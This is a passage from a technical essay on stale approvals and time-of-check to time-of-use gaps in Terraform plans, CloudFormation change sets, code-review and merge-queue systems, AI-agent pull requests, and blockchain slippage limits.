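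The error can also appear when an input changes. In the bug report *Terraform reports an "inconsistent final plan" if a templatefile changes*, a configuration creates one file from the text of another, greeting.txt, which somebody edits between plan and apply. Terraform reads greeting.txt again during the apply, gets a different result from the approved one, and stops, preventing a change that nobody had approved. The reporter expected Terraform either to report that the file had changed or to use the text from planning time. Instead, Terraform displayed a message attributing the error to a bug in the provider, which could lead an engineer to look for the cause in the wrong place.

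When a plan marks a value as unknown, Terraform has nothing to compare the final value against, so the reviewer is approving any value that results. This is harmless for a random name, but the unknown settings in the tutorial's plan also include whether the server gets a public internet address. A reviewer who accepts that plan has not decided whether outsiders can reach the server. She can ask the engineer to set the value to "no" in the configuration, so that the preview shows it and the final check enforces it. If nobody can choose the value in advance, the team can first create the resource that generates it, then make a second plan for everything that depends on it. A team can also have a program reject any plan in which certain settings are unknown, since the plan file lists the unknown settings.

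Terraform also hides values that an engineer has marked as sensitive. In the tutorial, a new secret key forces Terraform to destroy one resource and create a replacement. The reviewer can see and approve the replacement, but she can't confirm that the new key is correct because it's hidden.

### Locking through review or planning again

Terraform's own lock lasts for one operation. If Carla runs apply without a saved plan, Terraform locks the state, makes a plan and waits for her answer, according to HashiCorp's documentation, so the lock stays in place while she reads. With a saved plan, Terraform releases the lock after planning and takes it again at apply, so the version check is the only protection against state changes made during her review.

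Atlantis, a tool that runs Terraform from comments on a pull request (a proposed code change that colleagues review), adds a longer lock. Atlantis' *terraform and the dangers of applying locally* gives the example of Alice, who has a plan under review, and Bob, who needs to make an emergency change in the same directory. Atlantis blocks Bob's plan until Alice merges her pull request or someone deletes her plan. Bob can get around the lock by applying his change from his own computer. Atlantis saves Alice's plan to a file, so Terraform's version check then rejects it as stale. Neither the lock nor the version check protects Alice from an edit made in the cloud console.

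The alternative is to let everyone work and plan again just before applying. Planning again includes a refresh, so it would have shown Carla's team that the server was now "large". But the new plan may differ from the one the reviewer approved, so a pipeline that replans and applies without asking can make changes nobody has reviewed. The early notes on Terraform's state describe people making this mistake by hand. They saved a plan, reviewed it, and then ran apply without naming the file, which made Terraform create a new plan. This seemed to work until the new plan was slightly different. Terraform now shows the new plan and asks for confirmation, unless the user has switched the prompt off.

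A safer pipeline would save the new plan, compare it with the approved one, and apply the new one only if they match. Terraform has no command for comparing two plans. The forum thread on stale plans suggests printing both as text and comparing them, which works if a person reads the comparison but may flag differences that don't matter. Two plans can also match even if a value that was unknown when they were made turns out to be different, and someone can still change a resource through the console in the seconds after the second refresh.

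### Do busy teams have to replan constantly?

Strict refusal causes problems for teams that share one state file. In the "inconsistent final plan" discussion, one user defended the error as intended, since nobody should want to apply a plan if the infrastructure has changed in the meantime. Another replied that this was unfriendly to automation, because a pipeline can't simply run the plan again at that point. A failed apply can also create extra work in tfaction, another tool for running Terraform from pull requests. Its documentation page *Follow-up PR* explains that rerunning a failed apply fails again because the plan is now stale, so the change needs a new pull request, which tfaction can create automatically.

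The defence that the infrastructure has changed holds when Marcus has moved the server, but it doesn't justify a refusal because he started tracking an unrelated bucket. The better defence is that a needless refusal costs a few minutes of computing and a quick comparison, while a wrong apply can destroy a database. How often a team pays that cost depends on how busy its state file is. With the formula exp(−rw) from the first section, the chance that a plan is still valid after review is:

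| Review time | One state file, 1 apply an hour | Ten equally busy state files, 0.1 applies an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 78% | 98% |
| 2 hours | 14% | 82% |
| 8 hours | 0.03% | 45% |

A team in the middle column can review faster or divide its infrastructure among several state files. But each serial covers only its own file, so if a plan for the servers relies on a network address from another state file, a change to that address won't make the plan stale.

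A lock wouldn't solve the busiest team's problem either. If each review takes two hours and holds the lock throughout, at most four changes can go through in an eight-hour day, but eight arrive. The queue would grow every day, and an emergency fix would have to wait in it or bypass it.

### CloudFormation change sets

AWS's own tool for the same job is CloudFormation. An engineer describes the infrastructure in a template, from which CloudFormation creates a group of resources called a stack. To update the stack, she can create a change set, which previews the changes, and execute it after review.

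An ordinary change set works from the templates, so it can miss drift that exists before someone requests the preview. If Marcus had made the server "large" in the console a week earlier, Carla's change set would still show "micro" to "small". AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets* attributes such drift mainly to engineers who use the console to fix incidents, and warns that the drift can cause unexpected changes in later deployments.

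In November 2025, AWS (2025) introduced drift-aware change sets, which compare the template with the resources' actual state. With one of these, Carla's preview would show a cut from "large" to "small", and her reviewer could stop the change. If the team decides to keep Marcus's change, it can write "large" into the template. CloudFormation then clears the resource's drift status without modifying the resource, according to AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets*.

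This brings CloudFormation's preview closer to Terraform's, which for years has refreshed its view of the real resources at planning time. Both previews show the resources as they were when the tool made the comparison, so a reviewer who opens one the next morning won't see an edit someone made in the console overnight.

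## Code approvals after new commits or a rebase

On most software projects, colleagues review a pull request before its changes join the main code. Each commit in the request is a saved version of the code. Git, the program that stores these versions, identifies each commit by a hash computed from the files, the message, the dates and the previous commit's hash. A rebase rebuilds the request's commits on top of a newer version of the main code, which gives them new hashes even if the author's edits stay the same.

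Suppose Leo opens a pull request that adds a page of salary reports to a company's internal website. Ruth reviews and approves it. Before anyone merges it into the main code, Leo pushes another commit, which may fix a typo in a comment or may change "allow: managers" to "allow: everyone". Ruth hasn't seen the new commit, and whether her approval still counts depends on what the software attached it to.

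### Request, commit, patch or result

An approval can apply to the whole request, whatever it later contains, or to one exact commit, identified by its hash. It can also apply to the patch, meaning the lines that the request adds and removes, usually with a few unchanged lines around them. Or it can apply to the resulting files, the complete code after the merge.

| Approval belongs to | New commit that edits the code | Edited commit message | Rebase without conflicts |
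|---|---|---|---|
| the request as a whole | survives | survives | survives |
| the exact commit | ends | ends | ends |
| the patch | ends | survives | survives |
| the resulting files | ends | survives | ends if the main code's files have changed |

Ruth read Leo's patch, but the website will run the resulting files. A rebase can change the program around the patch without changing the patch itself, so an approval of the patch can remain in place even though the resulting program is new.

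### GitHub's rules

On GitHub, the largest site for hosting shared code, a push to a pull request leaves earlier approvals in place by default, so Ruth's approval would cover either of Leo's commits. Administrators can set a repository to dismiss stale approvals instead. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that the site records the diff, its display of the patch, when a reviewer approves. If the diff later changes, this setting dismisses the approval and blocks merging until someone approves the request again.

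The diff can change even if Leo pushes nothing. GitHub computes it from the merge base, which is the last commit that the request and the main code share, and merging a related request can move the merge base. Since the changes in GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), a new merge base also makes an approval stale, although in most cases the approval survives if the new merge base introduces no new changes.

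The 2023 changes closed two other gaps. Before then, a programmer could create the merge locally, add edits that no reviewer had seen, and push the result. GitHub accepted the merge as long as it had the right parent commits. Now the contents of a manual merge must match those of the merge GitHub would have created. In the table's terms, GitHub now checks the resulting files in addition to requiring approval of the patch.

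The second gap arose when several pull requests pointed to the same commit and target. GitHub added their approvals together, so code could be merged even if no single request had enough. An approval now counts only for the request on which the reviewer gave it. However, an approved request still has to wait if another open request with the same newest commit has a pending or rejected review.

GitHub also offers a weaker rule that requires someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve that push. Earlier approvals stay valid. If the company requires two approvals, Ruth's old one and a new one from her colleague Sam are enough, even if Sam looks only at Leo's last commit and Ruth never sees it. GitHub describes this as a compromise for complex requests with many reviewers, and recommends dismissing stale approvals if a team worries that people will add unapproved content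 to approved requests.

The rule can also penalise helpful reviewers. Houwing points out in *What's GitHub's new require approval of the most recent push policy* that a reviewer who applies a small suggestion herself becomes the latest person to push, so someone else must approve the request. By default, none of these protections apply to the repository's administrators.

### GitLab's patch comparison

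GitLab, which calls pull requests merge requests, used to have a setting that removed all approvals whenever anyone added commits. GitLab's *Smarter approval resets in merge requests* explains that authors who rebased, or who merged the latest main code into their request, had to collect approvals again even though their proposed change did the same thing as before.

After each push, GitLab now compares the new patch-id, a fingerprint of the diff, with the previous one to decide whether to reset approvals, according to its *Merge request approval settings*. Git leaves line numbers out of this fingerprint, so a patch still matches if somebody has added twenty lines further up the file. Administrators can also choose to keep all approvals or, according to an archived version of the settings page, to remove only those of code owners whose files changed. A code owner is a person whose approval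 a project requires for particular files.

GitLab removes approvals in the background, so GitLab's *Test gap*, a note on testing this feature, advises waiting about ten seconds and reloading the page. Unless the server blocks merging during this short delay, a change could be merged with an outdated approval. GitLab also tells people who automate approvals to make sure it has finished processing the commits before approving.

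Another GitLab rule stops anyone who adds commits to a request from approving it. Even a reviewer who only rebases the request loses her right to approve, and GitLab's *Allow approvals to persist after rebase* proposes an exception. Other products have also moved towards tying approvals to the patch. Bitbucket, Atlassian's hosting site, lets teams reset approvals after a push, and Atlassian's *We are introducing a new premium merge condition in the repository settings* announces an option to keep them if the diff is the same.

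### Gerrit's rules for copying votes

Gerrit, a review system used by Android and other large projects, calls each uploaded version of a change a patch set. Reviewers vote from −2 to +2, and by default a change needs a +2 on its latest patch set and no −2. For each type of vote, the project sets a condition under which Gerrit copies it to the next patch set. Gerrit's *Review Labels* lists the kinds of change that a condition can name:

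- no change, where only the hash is different
- no code change, where the commit message may also be different
- a trivial rebase, where the message and the diff are the same, including the lines around each edit, and Git had no conflicts to resolve
- a trivial rebase with a new message
- rework, which covers everything else

By default, Gerrit copies a reviewer's vote on the code after a trivial rebase, but not after an edit to the commit message. Many projects also have a Verified vote, which an automated system uses to record that the code compiles and passes its tests. Gerrit's standard configuration copies that vote after an edit to the commit message, but not after a rebase onto changed code. These defaults make sense because the reviewer read the patch and its message, while the test system ran the resulting files.

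If Gerrit doesn't copy Ruth's vote, it notifies Leo that the vote is outdated and puts the change back on Ruth's list. Unlike an approval, which a new version can end, a −2 is a veto that stays in force across all patch sets until she changes it.

Gerrit also handles a push that arrives while Ruth is reading. Suppose she opens patch set 3 and Leo uploads patch set 4 before she votes. Her vote belongs to patch set 3, and Gerrit copies it to patch set 4 only if the condition allows. According to GitHub's documentation, the approved diff is the one at the moment of approval, which may be later than when she read the code.

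Projects can choose much looser conditions. One option copies votes if the new patch set touches the same list of files, so Leo could change any line in those files and keep the votes. Another copies them if the uploader belongs to a trusted group. Gerrit recommends identifying that group by its permanent identifier, because if someone renames the group, another group could take the old name and gain the exemption. The Unix file race had the same weakness, since a name led to a different file after the check.

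Upspin is an open-source project for sharing files. The configuration in its *Migrate label configs to copy conditions* copies every +2 approval to every later patch set, even after rework, so an approval in effect applies to the request as a whole.

### A push that arrives before the merge

Suppose Ruth's approval is current and she is about to merge. Her screen shows commit A as the head, the newest commit in the request. Leo pushes commit B, which reaches the server just before her merge instruction. If her instruction is only "merge request 12", the server merges the current head, which is now B.

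A team can prevent this by sending the expected hash, so the instruction becomes "merge request 12 if its head is still A". The hash works like the version number on a stock record. GitHub's manual page *gh pr merge* lists a command-line option that allows the merge only if the head matches a given hash. GitLab's merge interface has a similar optional parameter. McGivern wrote in a note on a change to GitLab's code that a mismatch produces a 409 error and a message with the current head. Kubernetes also returns a 409 error for a mismatch.

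Bazel, a tool for building software, had a review bot that checked for new commits during its analysis but not at the merge. The bot recorded the pull request's head commit when it began its analysis, read it again at the end, and stopped if the two differed. Otherwise, it told GitHub to merge the pull request without naming a commit. Bazel's *bcr-pr-reviewer* explains that someone could push a new commit between the second reading and the merge, and the bot would merge code it had not analysed. The fix was to send the analysed commit's hash with the merge instruction. The note presents this as extra hardening and reports no attack.

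The hash must come from the version the reviewer or bot examined. A script that fetches the current head just before merging and sends that hash would approve B along with everything else.

Some approvals don't include a commit hash. In OpenShift Pipelines, Red Hat's system for building and testing software, an administrator could allow tests to run on an outsider's pull request by commenting "/ok-to-test". GitHub's notification of the comment did not include a commit hash, so the system had to look up the pull request's details separately. Red Hat's *Mitigate the Time-of-Check to Time-of-Use (TOCTOU) race condition vulnerability* describes how the outsider could push different code between the comment and the lookup, and the system would run it. Red Hat added a setting that requires the administrator to include the hash in the comment.

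Dismissing stale approvals also gives some protection against the race, because the request loses its approval once the server has processed Leo's push. The expected hash also works where dismissal is switched off and for administrators exempt from the rules. The hash covers only the head of Leo's request, so other people's merges can still change the result.

### How often does code change after approval?

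No published study appears to count how often code changes between approval and merge, or how many repeat reviews a dismissal rule causes, but figures are available for related measures.

In *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging*, Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues (2022) analysed 569,914 reviews from open-source projects on Gerrit and a similar system, Phabricator. They excluded GitHub because only 4 of 100 randomly chosen projects used its formal reviews, and those used them inconsistently. They estimated that cutting the wait between acceptance and merging could speed up Phabricator reviews by 29 to 63%, so accepted code there often spends a large part of its time waiting. Phabricator needs a person to start the merge, whereas Gerrit by default starts it automatically once a change meets the conditions. The study did not measure what changed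 during the wait.

*An Empirical Study on the Amount of Changes Required for Merge Request* (2025) finds that 66 to 73% of merge requests in four projects, including the drawing program Inkscape, changed during review. Up to 28% of those changed by at least 200 lines. Most of these changes were probably responses to comments before the final approval, so the figures are at best an upper limit on how often code changes after approval. *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (2026) counts rebases as well as revisions. Its figures suggest that most changes have few rebases or none while a small number have dozens, so a rule that cancels approvals after each rebase would mainly affect a minority of changes.

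Research on pull requests written by AI coding agents has grown quickly, but it doesn't fill the gap. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's. Revised requests from both groups typically had two further commits before the merge, but the count doesn't separate commits made before approval from those made after.

Many studies use AIDev, a collection of more than 900,000 such requests from GitHub. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) notes that the collection has no timestamps for individual commits, so its researchers fetched them separately from GitHub. Those timestamps show when someone wrote a commit and when someone last applied it to a branch, but not when it was pushed. A programmer can do the first two on Monday and push on Wednesday, after an approval on Tuesday. A good study would need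 the time of each push, or a record of which commit each reviewer approved.

Many agents' pull requests may have no human approval to go stale. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt these agents. An automated reviewer can review the code again after every push without making anyone wait until the next day, although each review uses computing time.

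Measures of review coverage can include commits that no reviewer saw. The tool in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) counts a commit as reviewed if it belongs to a pull request that someone reviewed on GitHub, so Leo's last commit counts as reviewed even if Ruth never saw it.

### The spelling fix and the permission line

In *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source software security, recommends dismissing approvals after every new commit. Otherwise, a developer can replace code after it has been approved, and an attacker can wait for approval and then add dangerous code just before the merge.

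A maintainer of osquery, a tool for monitoring computers, argued in the project's chat against dismissing approvals after new commits. He often approved a colleague's pull request while suggesting a minor correction. When the colleague made the correction, GitHub dismissed the approval and blocked the merge. He was willing to accept the code either way and trusted the colleague, so he saw little risk in letting the approval stand.

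His argument fits Leo's spelling fix, but a rule that lets the fix through would probably let the permission change through too. If approvals belong to the request, both edits can be merged without another review, and if they belong to the commit, the patch or the resulting files, both edits need a new approval. A limit on the number of changed lines wouldn't separate them, because each changes one line in one file. GitLab's code-owner option would, but only if the permission line is in a file whose owner had approved the request and the spelling mistake isn't. A spelling fix is harmless in a comment, but correcting "recieve" can break another program if that program looks up a field by that name.

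Software can check whether a patch is the same after a rebase, but judging whether a new edit is harmless requires understanding what it does. This favours keeping approvals when the patch is identical and dismissing them when it has changed at all. As with Terraform's stale plans, a needless refusal also does far less harm than a wrong change, which here would show everyone's salary to the whole company.

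Dismissing an approval needlessly mostly causes waiting. If 20 of a team's 100 monthly requests get a late push and each second look takes five minutes, the reviewers spend 100 minutes a month on them. But Kudrjavets and colleagues cite earlier research that puts a typical review at about 24 hours, so each of those 20 requests might be delayed by a day. Reviewers who are often asked to re-approve may also start clicking without reading, which is a good reason not to ask them after harmless rebases. Showing Ruth only the lines changed since her approval would make her second look quicker and the permission line hard to miss.

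A narrower rule could meet the osquery maintainer's objection. If Ruth writes her correction as exact replacement text, the system could accept either the patch she read or that patch with her correction applied, and dismiss her approval after any other push. This rule would let Leo fix the spelling without waiting and still stop the permission change. None of the GitHub, GitLab or Gerrit rules described here works this way.

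## Approved code changes that break each other

Two patches can each be merged exactly as their reviewers approved them and still break the program together. Git combines patches automatically unless they edit the same or neighbouring parts of a file, in which case it reports a textual conflict for a person to resolve. A semantic merge conflict occurs when two patches combine without a textual conflict but the resulting program is wrong.

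### Dollars and cents

An online shop has a function that returns an item's price in dollars, and one other function that calls it:

```python
def price(item):
    return item.dollars

def total(item, quantity):
    return price(item) * quantity
```

Nina changes the price function to return cents and corrects the existing caller:

```python
def price(item):
    return item.dollars * 100

def total(item, quantity):
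    return price(item) * quantity / 100
```

Meanwhile Omar, working from the old code, adds a delivery charge in a new file. Delivery costs 5 dollars, or nothing for items priced at 50 dollars or more:

```python
def delivery(item):
    return 0 if price(item) >= 50 else 5
```

Ruth reviews both pull requests and approves them. Each is correct when added to the old code and passes its tests. They edit different files, so Git merges them without a warning. A 12-dollar mug now has a price of 1,200, and the shop delivers it free.

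Nina looked for callers of the price function before Omar added his, and Omar read the function before Nina changed it. Each change relied on something the other altered, as with the two purchases that overspent one budget.

### How often clean merges fail

In *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts* (2011), Brun, Holmes and colleagues studied merges in the histories of nine open-source projects. For the three projects with test suites they could run, they built each merged version and ran its tests. These projects were Git, the Perl 5 programming language and the storage system Voldemort.

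| Project | Merges | Textual conflicts | Clean merges that failed to build or failed tests | Share of clean merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git | 1,362 | 227 | 55 | 4.8% |
| Perl 5 | 185 | 14 | 58 | 34% |
| Voldemort | 147 | 25 | 20 | 16% |
| All three | 1,694 | 266 | 133 | 9.3% |

About one clean merge in eleven failed. One sentence in the paper gives a much higher rate, 33% of 399 clean merges, but by the paper's own figures 399 is the number of conflicts of all kinds. *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2013), the journal version, correctly states in its introduction that a third of the conflicts were of a kind that Git doesn't report.

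The rate varies so much between the projects that the average is a poor guide to any other project. The rate may also include merges where one side was already broken, but it leaves out every conflict that the projects' own tests missed.

Generating new tests for each merge can find more of these conflicts. Da Silva, Borba and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests*, give an example based on a real Java project. A text-cleaning routine removed extra spaces twice. Two developers each noticed the duplication and deleted a different call, so the merged program no longer removed extra spaces.

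Their tool, SAM, generates tests and runs them on four versions of the program: the common starting point, each developer's version, and the merged one. If a test passes on the first three and fails on the merged version, the two changes have probably interfered with each other. In 85 pairs of changes that the researchers had selected and checked by hand, SAM found 9 of 28 known conflicts and raised few false alarms. Because they selected the pairs, these numbers don't show how common such conflicts are. SAM only checks parts of the code that both developers edited, so it would skip Nina and Omar's conflict.

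At Uber, the risk of a conflict grew with the number of code changes pending at the same time. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani et al., 2019) examined nine months of changes to the company's phone apps, where the code for each app is kept in one very large repository. It covered changes that were pending together and touched the same logical parts of the code. A real conflict meant that the earlier changes worked together and the newest worked alone, but all of them combined broke the main code. The chance of a real conflict was 5% with two such changes and 40% with 16.

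If the newest of 16 changes had an independent 5% chance of clashing with each of the other 15, its chance of clashing with at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The real growth is slower but still steep. Uber also counts textual conflicts, so Git would have caught some of these.

A change can break the main code even if it was updated shortly before being submitted. Changes based on a copy of the main code between one and ten hours old still had a 10 to 20% chance of breaking it. In one week before Uber introduced its queue, the main code of its iPhone app built and passed its tests only 52% of the time.

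### Three changes in a merge queue

A merge queue tests each approved change together with the changes ahead of it before any of them reach the main code. The simplest kind tests one change at a time, which is too slow for a large company. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues calculate that if a company makes a thousand changes a day and each takes half an hour to test, the last in line would wait more than 20 days.

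Suppose that Nina's change is first in the queue, Omar's is second, and Priya's edit to a help page is third. A full test run takes 30 minutes. Omar's tests include one that expects a 5-dollar delivery charge on a 12-dollar mug. In the procedure described in GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, GitHub creates a temporary branch for each request and starts the tests on all three without waiting for earlier results:

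- the main code with Nina's change
- the main code with Nina's and Omar's changes
- the main code with all three changes

If every run passes, all three changes can merge after 30 minutes, instead of the 90 needed to test them one at a time. Here the first run passes but the second fails, because the mug now ships free. GitHub removes Omar's request from the queue, rebuilds the third branch with only Nina's and Priya's changes, and tests it again. Nina's change is ready after 30 minutes and Priya's after 60. Omar has to correct his code and rejoin the queue.

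This is speculative testing, which means starting tests whose results may not be needed. GitHub always tests each change as if everything ahead of it in the queue will pass, so one failure restarts all the runs behind it. If each change has a 95% chance of passing, 20 in a row will pass only 36% of the time. Moving an urgent request to the front also restarts every run in progress.

Uber's SubmitQueue also considers other outcomes. Three changes have seven possible combinations to test, but the queue will use only three of the results, one for each change, and which three depends on which changes pass. Running all seven would decide all three changes in 30 minutes whatever the results, but n changes need 2ⁿ − 1 runs, which is over a million for 20 changes.

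SubmitQueue therefore estimates how likely it is to need each result and runs the likeliest first. Suppose each change has a 90% chance of passing alone, and Omar's has a 5% chance of conflicting with Nina's. Omar's then passes on top of Nina's with probability 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. For Priya's change, the four possible runs are:

| Changes tested with the main code | Needed if | Probability |
|---|---|---|
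| Nina, Omar, Priya | both earlier changes pass | 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% |
| Nina, Priya | Nina's passes, Omar's fails | 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5% |
| Omar, Priya | Nina's fails, Omar's passes | 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% |
| Priya | both fail | 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% |

With enough machines for four runs, SubmitQueue would add a run of "Nina, Priya" to the three that GitHub starts. Priya's change would then be ready after 30 minutes even though Omar's had failed. The real system calculates its probabilities with a statistical model trained on past changes, using features such as earlier test results and who wrote the code.

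SubmitQueue also saves time by testing unrelated changes separately. Comparing only the lists of modules that each change affects could miss the conflict between Nina's and Omar's changes. Omar's delivery code is a new module that doesn't exist in Nina's version, so the two lists have nothing in common. Uber's analysis also follows dependencies. The delivery module depends on the price function, so Nina's change affects it too, and the system tests the two changes together.

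To compare methods, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues fed real changes from 2018 into the system at fixed rates. At 500 changes an hour on 500 machines, the median wait with SubmitQueue was about 1.3 times that of an ideal system given every result in advance. The wait was nearly 9 times the ideal when the system assumed that every change would pass, as GitHub does, and 80 times the ideal with a single queue. Uber ran this comparison on its own closely connected code, where failures are disruptive, so a small project might notice little difference.

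Even good guesses waste some work. *CI at Scale* (2025), a follow-up from Uber, reports that SubmitQueue stopped many test runs early and held small changes behind large ones that conflicted with them. Uber says that after a redesign, testing used 53% fewer computing resources and waits were 37% shorter.

### What the queue checks again

A merge queue repeats the required automated tests on the combined code but doesn't repeat the review. GitHub requires Ruth's approval before a pull request can join the queue, and her approval covers only Omar's patch. Normally nobody reads the temporary branch, which has a different commit hash from his pull request.

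One GitHub setting also weakens the test guarantee. Administrators can let a request that failed its tests merge with a group, as long as the last request in the group passes. GitHub offers this for tests that sometimes fail even when the code is correct. But if Priya's change deleted the test with the mug, the last run would pass and Omar's fault would reach the main code.

If Omar had tested his delivery charge only with an 80-dollar lamp, the test would have passed on the combined code, because the lamp ships free whether the price function returns 80 or 8,000. The queue would then have merged the fault. Programmers often keep tests simple by replacing a function with a stand-in, and a test whose stand-in for the price function always returned 12 would also have missed the fault.

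If the tests detect a share d of semantic conflicts, the queue lets through 1 − d. A team with 50 such conflicts a month would merge 5 of them if its tests detected 90%, and 25 if they detected half. With the weaker tests, the queue would also reject 25 changes instead of 45, so someone who counted only rejections would think conflicts were rarer.

Some faults don't show up in ordinary tests. Before one release of Uber's rider app, programmers merged hundreds of changes within minutes, each of which had passed its own tests. Together they made the app much slower, and engineers spent several hours searching for the ones responsible. A queue would have caught the slowdown only if its required tests measured speed.

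Nina could have made the conflict easier to detect by giving the new function a different name, such as "price_in_cents", and deleting the old one. Omar's code would then have called a function that no longer existed, and even the test with the lamp would have failed. This works when an author recognises that the meaning has changed, which is probably true for changes of unit but not for every subtle change in behaviour.

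A tool could also ask the reviewer to look again when something her approval relied on has changed. If it treated the functions that Omar's patch calls as part of the read set, it could alert Ruth that the price function had changed and show her Nina's edit beside Omar's code. SubmitQueue already works out this kind of dependency, but only to decide what to test. The check would have to be narrow to avoid overwhelming reviewers. In Uber's iPhone code, modules depend on each other so heavily that a large share of changes count as potentially conflicting, and requiring a second review of each one would be too much work.

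### Pull requests from AI agents

AI coding agents can open many pull requests at once. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in 2,807 repositories and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent-written pull request in the same repository. In almost all of these overlapping pairs, the same product wrote both pull requests.

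They then took one pair from each of 747 repositories and tried to merge the two requests. They could test 716 pairs, and Git reported a textual conflict in 19.8% of the pairs by the same agent and 41.7% of the pairs by different agents. About four in ten of the conflicts were over whole files, where one request had edited a file that the other deleted or both had created the same file with different contents.

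Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, compared 107,026 requests from agents with the main code instead of with each other, and found textual conflicts in 27.7%. They included only requests that were still open or had been closed without merging, so the rate for all agents' requests is probably lower.

Textual conflicts take time to resolve, but Git stops the merge, so nobody gets an unexpected result. Neither study built or tested the merged code, so the rate of semantic conflicts between agents' changes remains unknown. That rate matters more here because it determines how often two approved changes produce a faulty program. If Uber's figures generalize, it will rise with the number of requests open at once.

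Queues are already under more load. GitHub (2026) began a plan in October 2025 to increase capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 had decided to design for thirty times its current scale. It says the main reason is the rapid growth of work by coding agents. It has also been making its merge queue more efficient for repositories that receive thousands of pull requests a day.

### A queue that undid earlier changes

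On 23 April 2026, GitHub's own queue merged changes that nobody had approved. The fault affected teams that used squash merging, which combines all the commits in a request into one new commit. When a group contained more than one request, the queue created incorrect commits, so merging a later request could undo the changes from an earlier one. In the shop's case, Priya's edit to the help page could have removed Nina's new price function.

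GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026) places the faulty merges between 16:05 and 20:43 UTC. They affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories. All the original commits were still stored in Git, but the main code in these repositories was wrong, and GitHub could not safely repair every repository automatically. The Stack's *GitHub bug messed up customer code, COO plays down incident* quotes Ryan Oksenhorn complaining that his company, Zipline, had received no help identifying the affected requests.

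Tests may not catch a fault like this, even if they run on the incorrect commit. Undoing Nina's change also removes the tests she added with it, so the remaining tests can all pass. A more reliable safeguard would be to compare each new commit with the approved patch just before it joins the main code. The comparison would have shown that Priya's commit not only edited the help page but also removed Nina's work, which was not in anything Ruth had read.

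## Simulated blockchain trades and slippage limits

On a public blockchain, strangers choose the order in which trades take effect, whereas a team with a merge queue agrees on the order of its changes. Some of these strangers make money by choosing an order that gives a waiting trade a worse price.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Its state is everyone's balances plus the data stored by smart contracts, which are programs that run on the ledger. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, has its own currency, ETH, and carries tokens such as USDC, which is worth about one dollar.

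### From a signature to a block

Suppose Elena wants to buy ETH with 30,000 USDC. Her wallet, the program that holds her secret key, prepares a transaction and simulates it. A computer with an up-to-date copy of the ledger runs the transaction on that copy without recording the result, and the wallet shows that she would spend 30,000 USDC and receive 9.901 ETH.

Elena then signs the transaction. Her signature covers the contract it calls, the amounts and any conditions, so changing any of them invalidates the signature. A sequence number prevents the transaction from running twice. But her signature doesn't fix the state of the ledger in which the transaction will run.

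By default, the transaction waits in the mempool, a pool of pending transactions that anyone can read. Specialised companies called block builders choose and order the transactions in the next block, generally favouring those that pay more. Ethereum adds a block about every twelve seconds and runs each block's transactions one at a time, each on the state that the previous one left. By the time Elena's transaction runs, other people may have traded in the same market.

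Uniswap, a large exchange that runs as smart contracts, warns developers that a successful simulation doesn't guarantee a successful trade, because prices and fees can change before the trade reaches the blockchain. *TxT* (2023), a study of transaction previews, describes this as a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem that makes it hard to offer blockchain users the kind of confirmation screen ordinary software has.

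### A pool with 1,000 ETH

Elena buys from a pool, a smart contract that holds two tokens and sets the price from the amounts it holds. In a constant-product pool without fees, every trade must leave the product of the two amounts unchanged. If the pool holds x USDC and y ETH, and a buyer puts in a USDC and takes out b ETH, then

(x + a)(y − b) = xy, so b = ya / (x + a).

*The Walls Have Ears* (2025), a study of trading attacks, gives the same formula with a fee included.

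The pool holds 3,000,000 USDC and 1,000 ETH, so Elena would receive 1,000 × 30,000 / 3,030,000, or about 9.901 ETH. At the starting price of 3,000 USDC, she would have received 10 ETH. The difference of about 1% is the price impact of her own purchase, which makes ETH scarcer in the pool. The preview already includes this impact. Uniswap's *Swaps* defines slippage as any further change in the price while the trade is pending.

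Elena accepts slippage of up to 0.5%, so her wallet multiplies 9.901 by 0.995 and writes the result, about 9.851 ETH, into the transaction as the minimum output. According to Uniswap's *Router02*, the exchange's contract reverts the transaction, undoing all its effects, if the trade would deliver less. Elena keeps her USDC but still pays the network's fee for the attempt.

Whether the trade goes through depends on how much other people buy first:

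| Someone else first spends | Pool before Elena's trade | ETH left after her trade | Elena would receive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3,000,000 USDC, 1,000 ETH | 990.099 | 9.901 ETH | passes |
| 7,500 USDC | 3,007,500 USDC, 997.506 ETH | 987.654 | 9.852 ETH | passes |
| 30,000 USDC | 3,030,000 USDC, 990.099 ETH | 980.392 | 9.707 ETH | reverts |

Each figure for the ETH in the pool is the constant product, 3,000,000,000, divided by the USDC in the pool at that point. The trade in the second row passes with only 0.0004 ETH to spare.

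The preview is wrong in the second and third rows, but Elena never receives less than she agreed to. The contract tests her minimum in the same transaction that makes the trade, so nobody can change the pool between the test and the trade. The test is a predicate, like the condition that a purchase must keep a department within its budget. A version check on the pool would have cancelled the trade after any purchase, even one of a single dollar, so in a busy pool Elena might never manage to trade.

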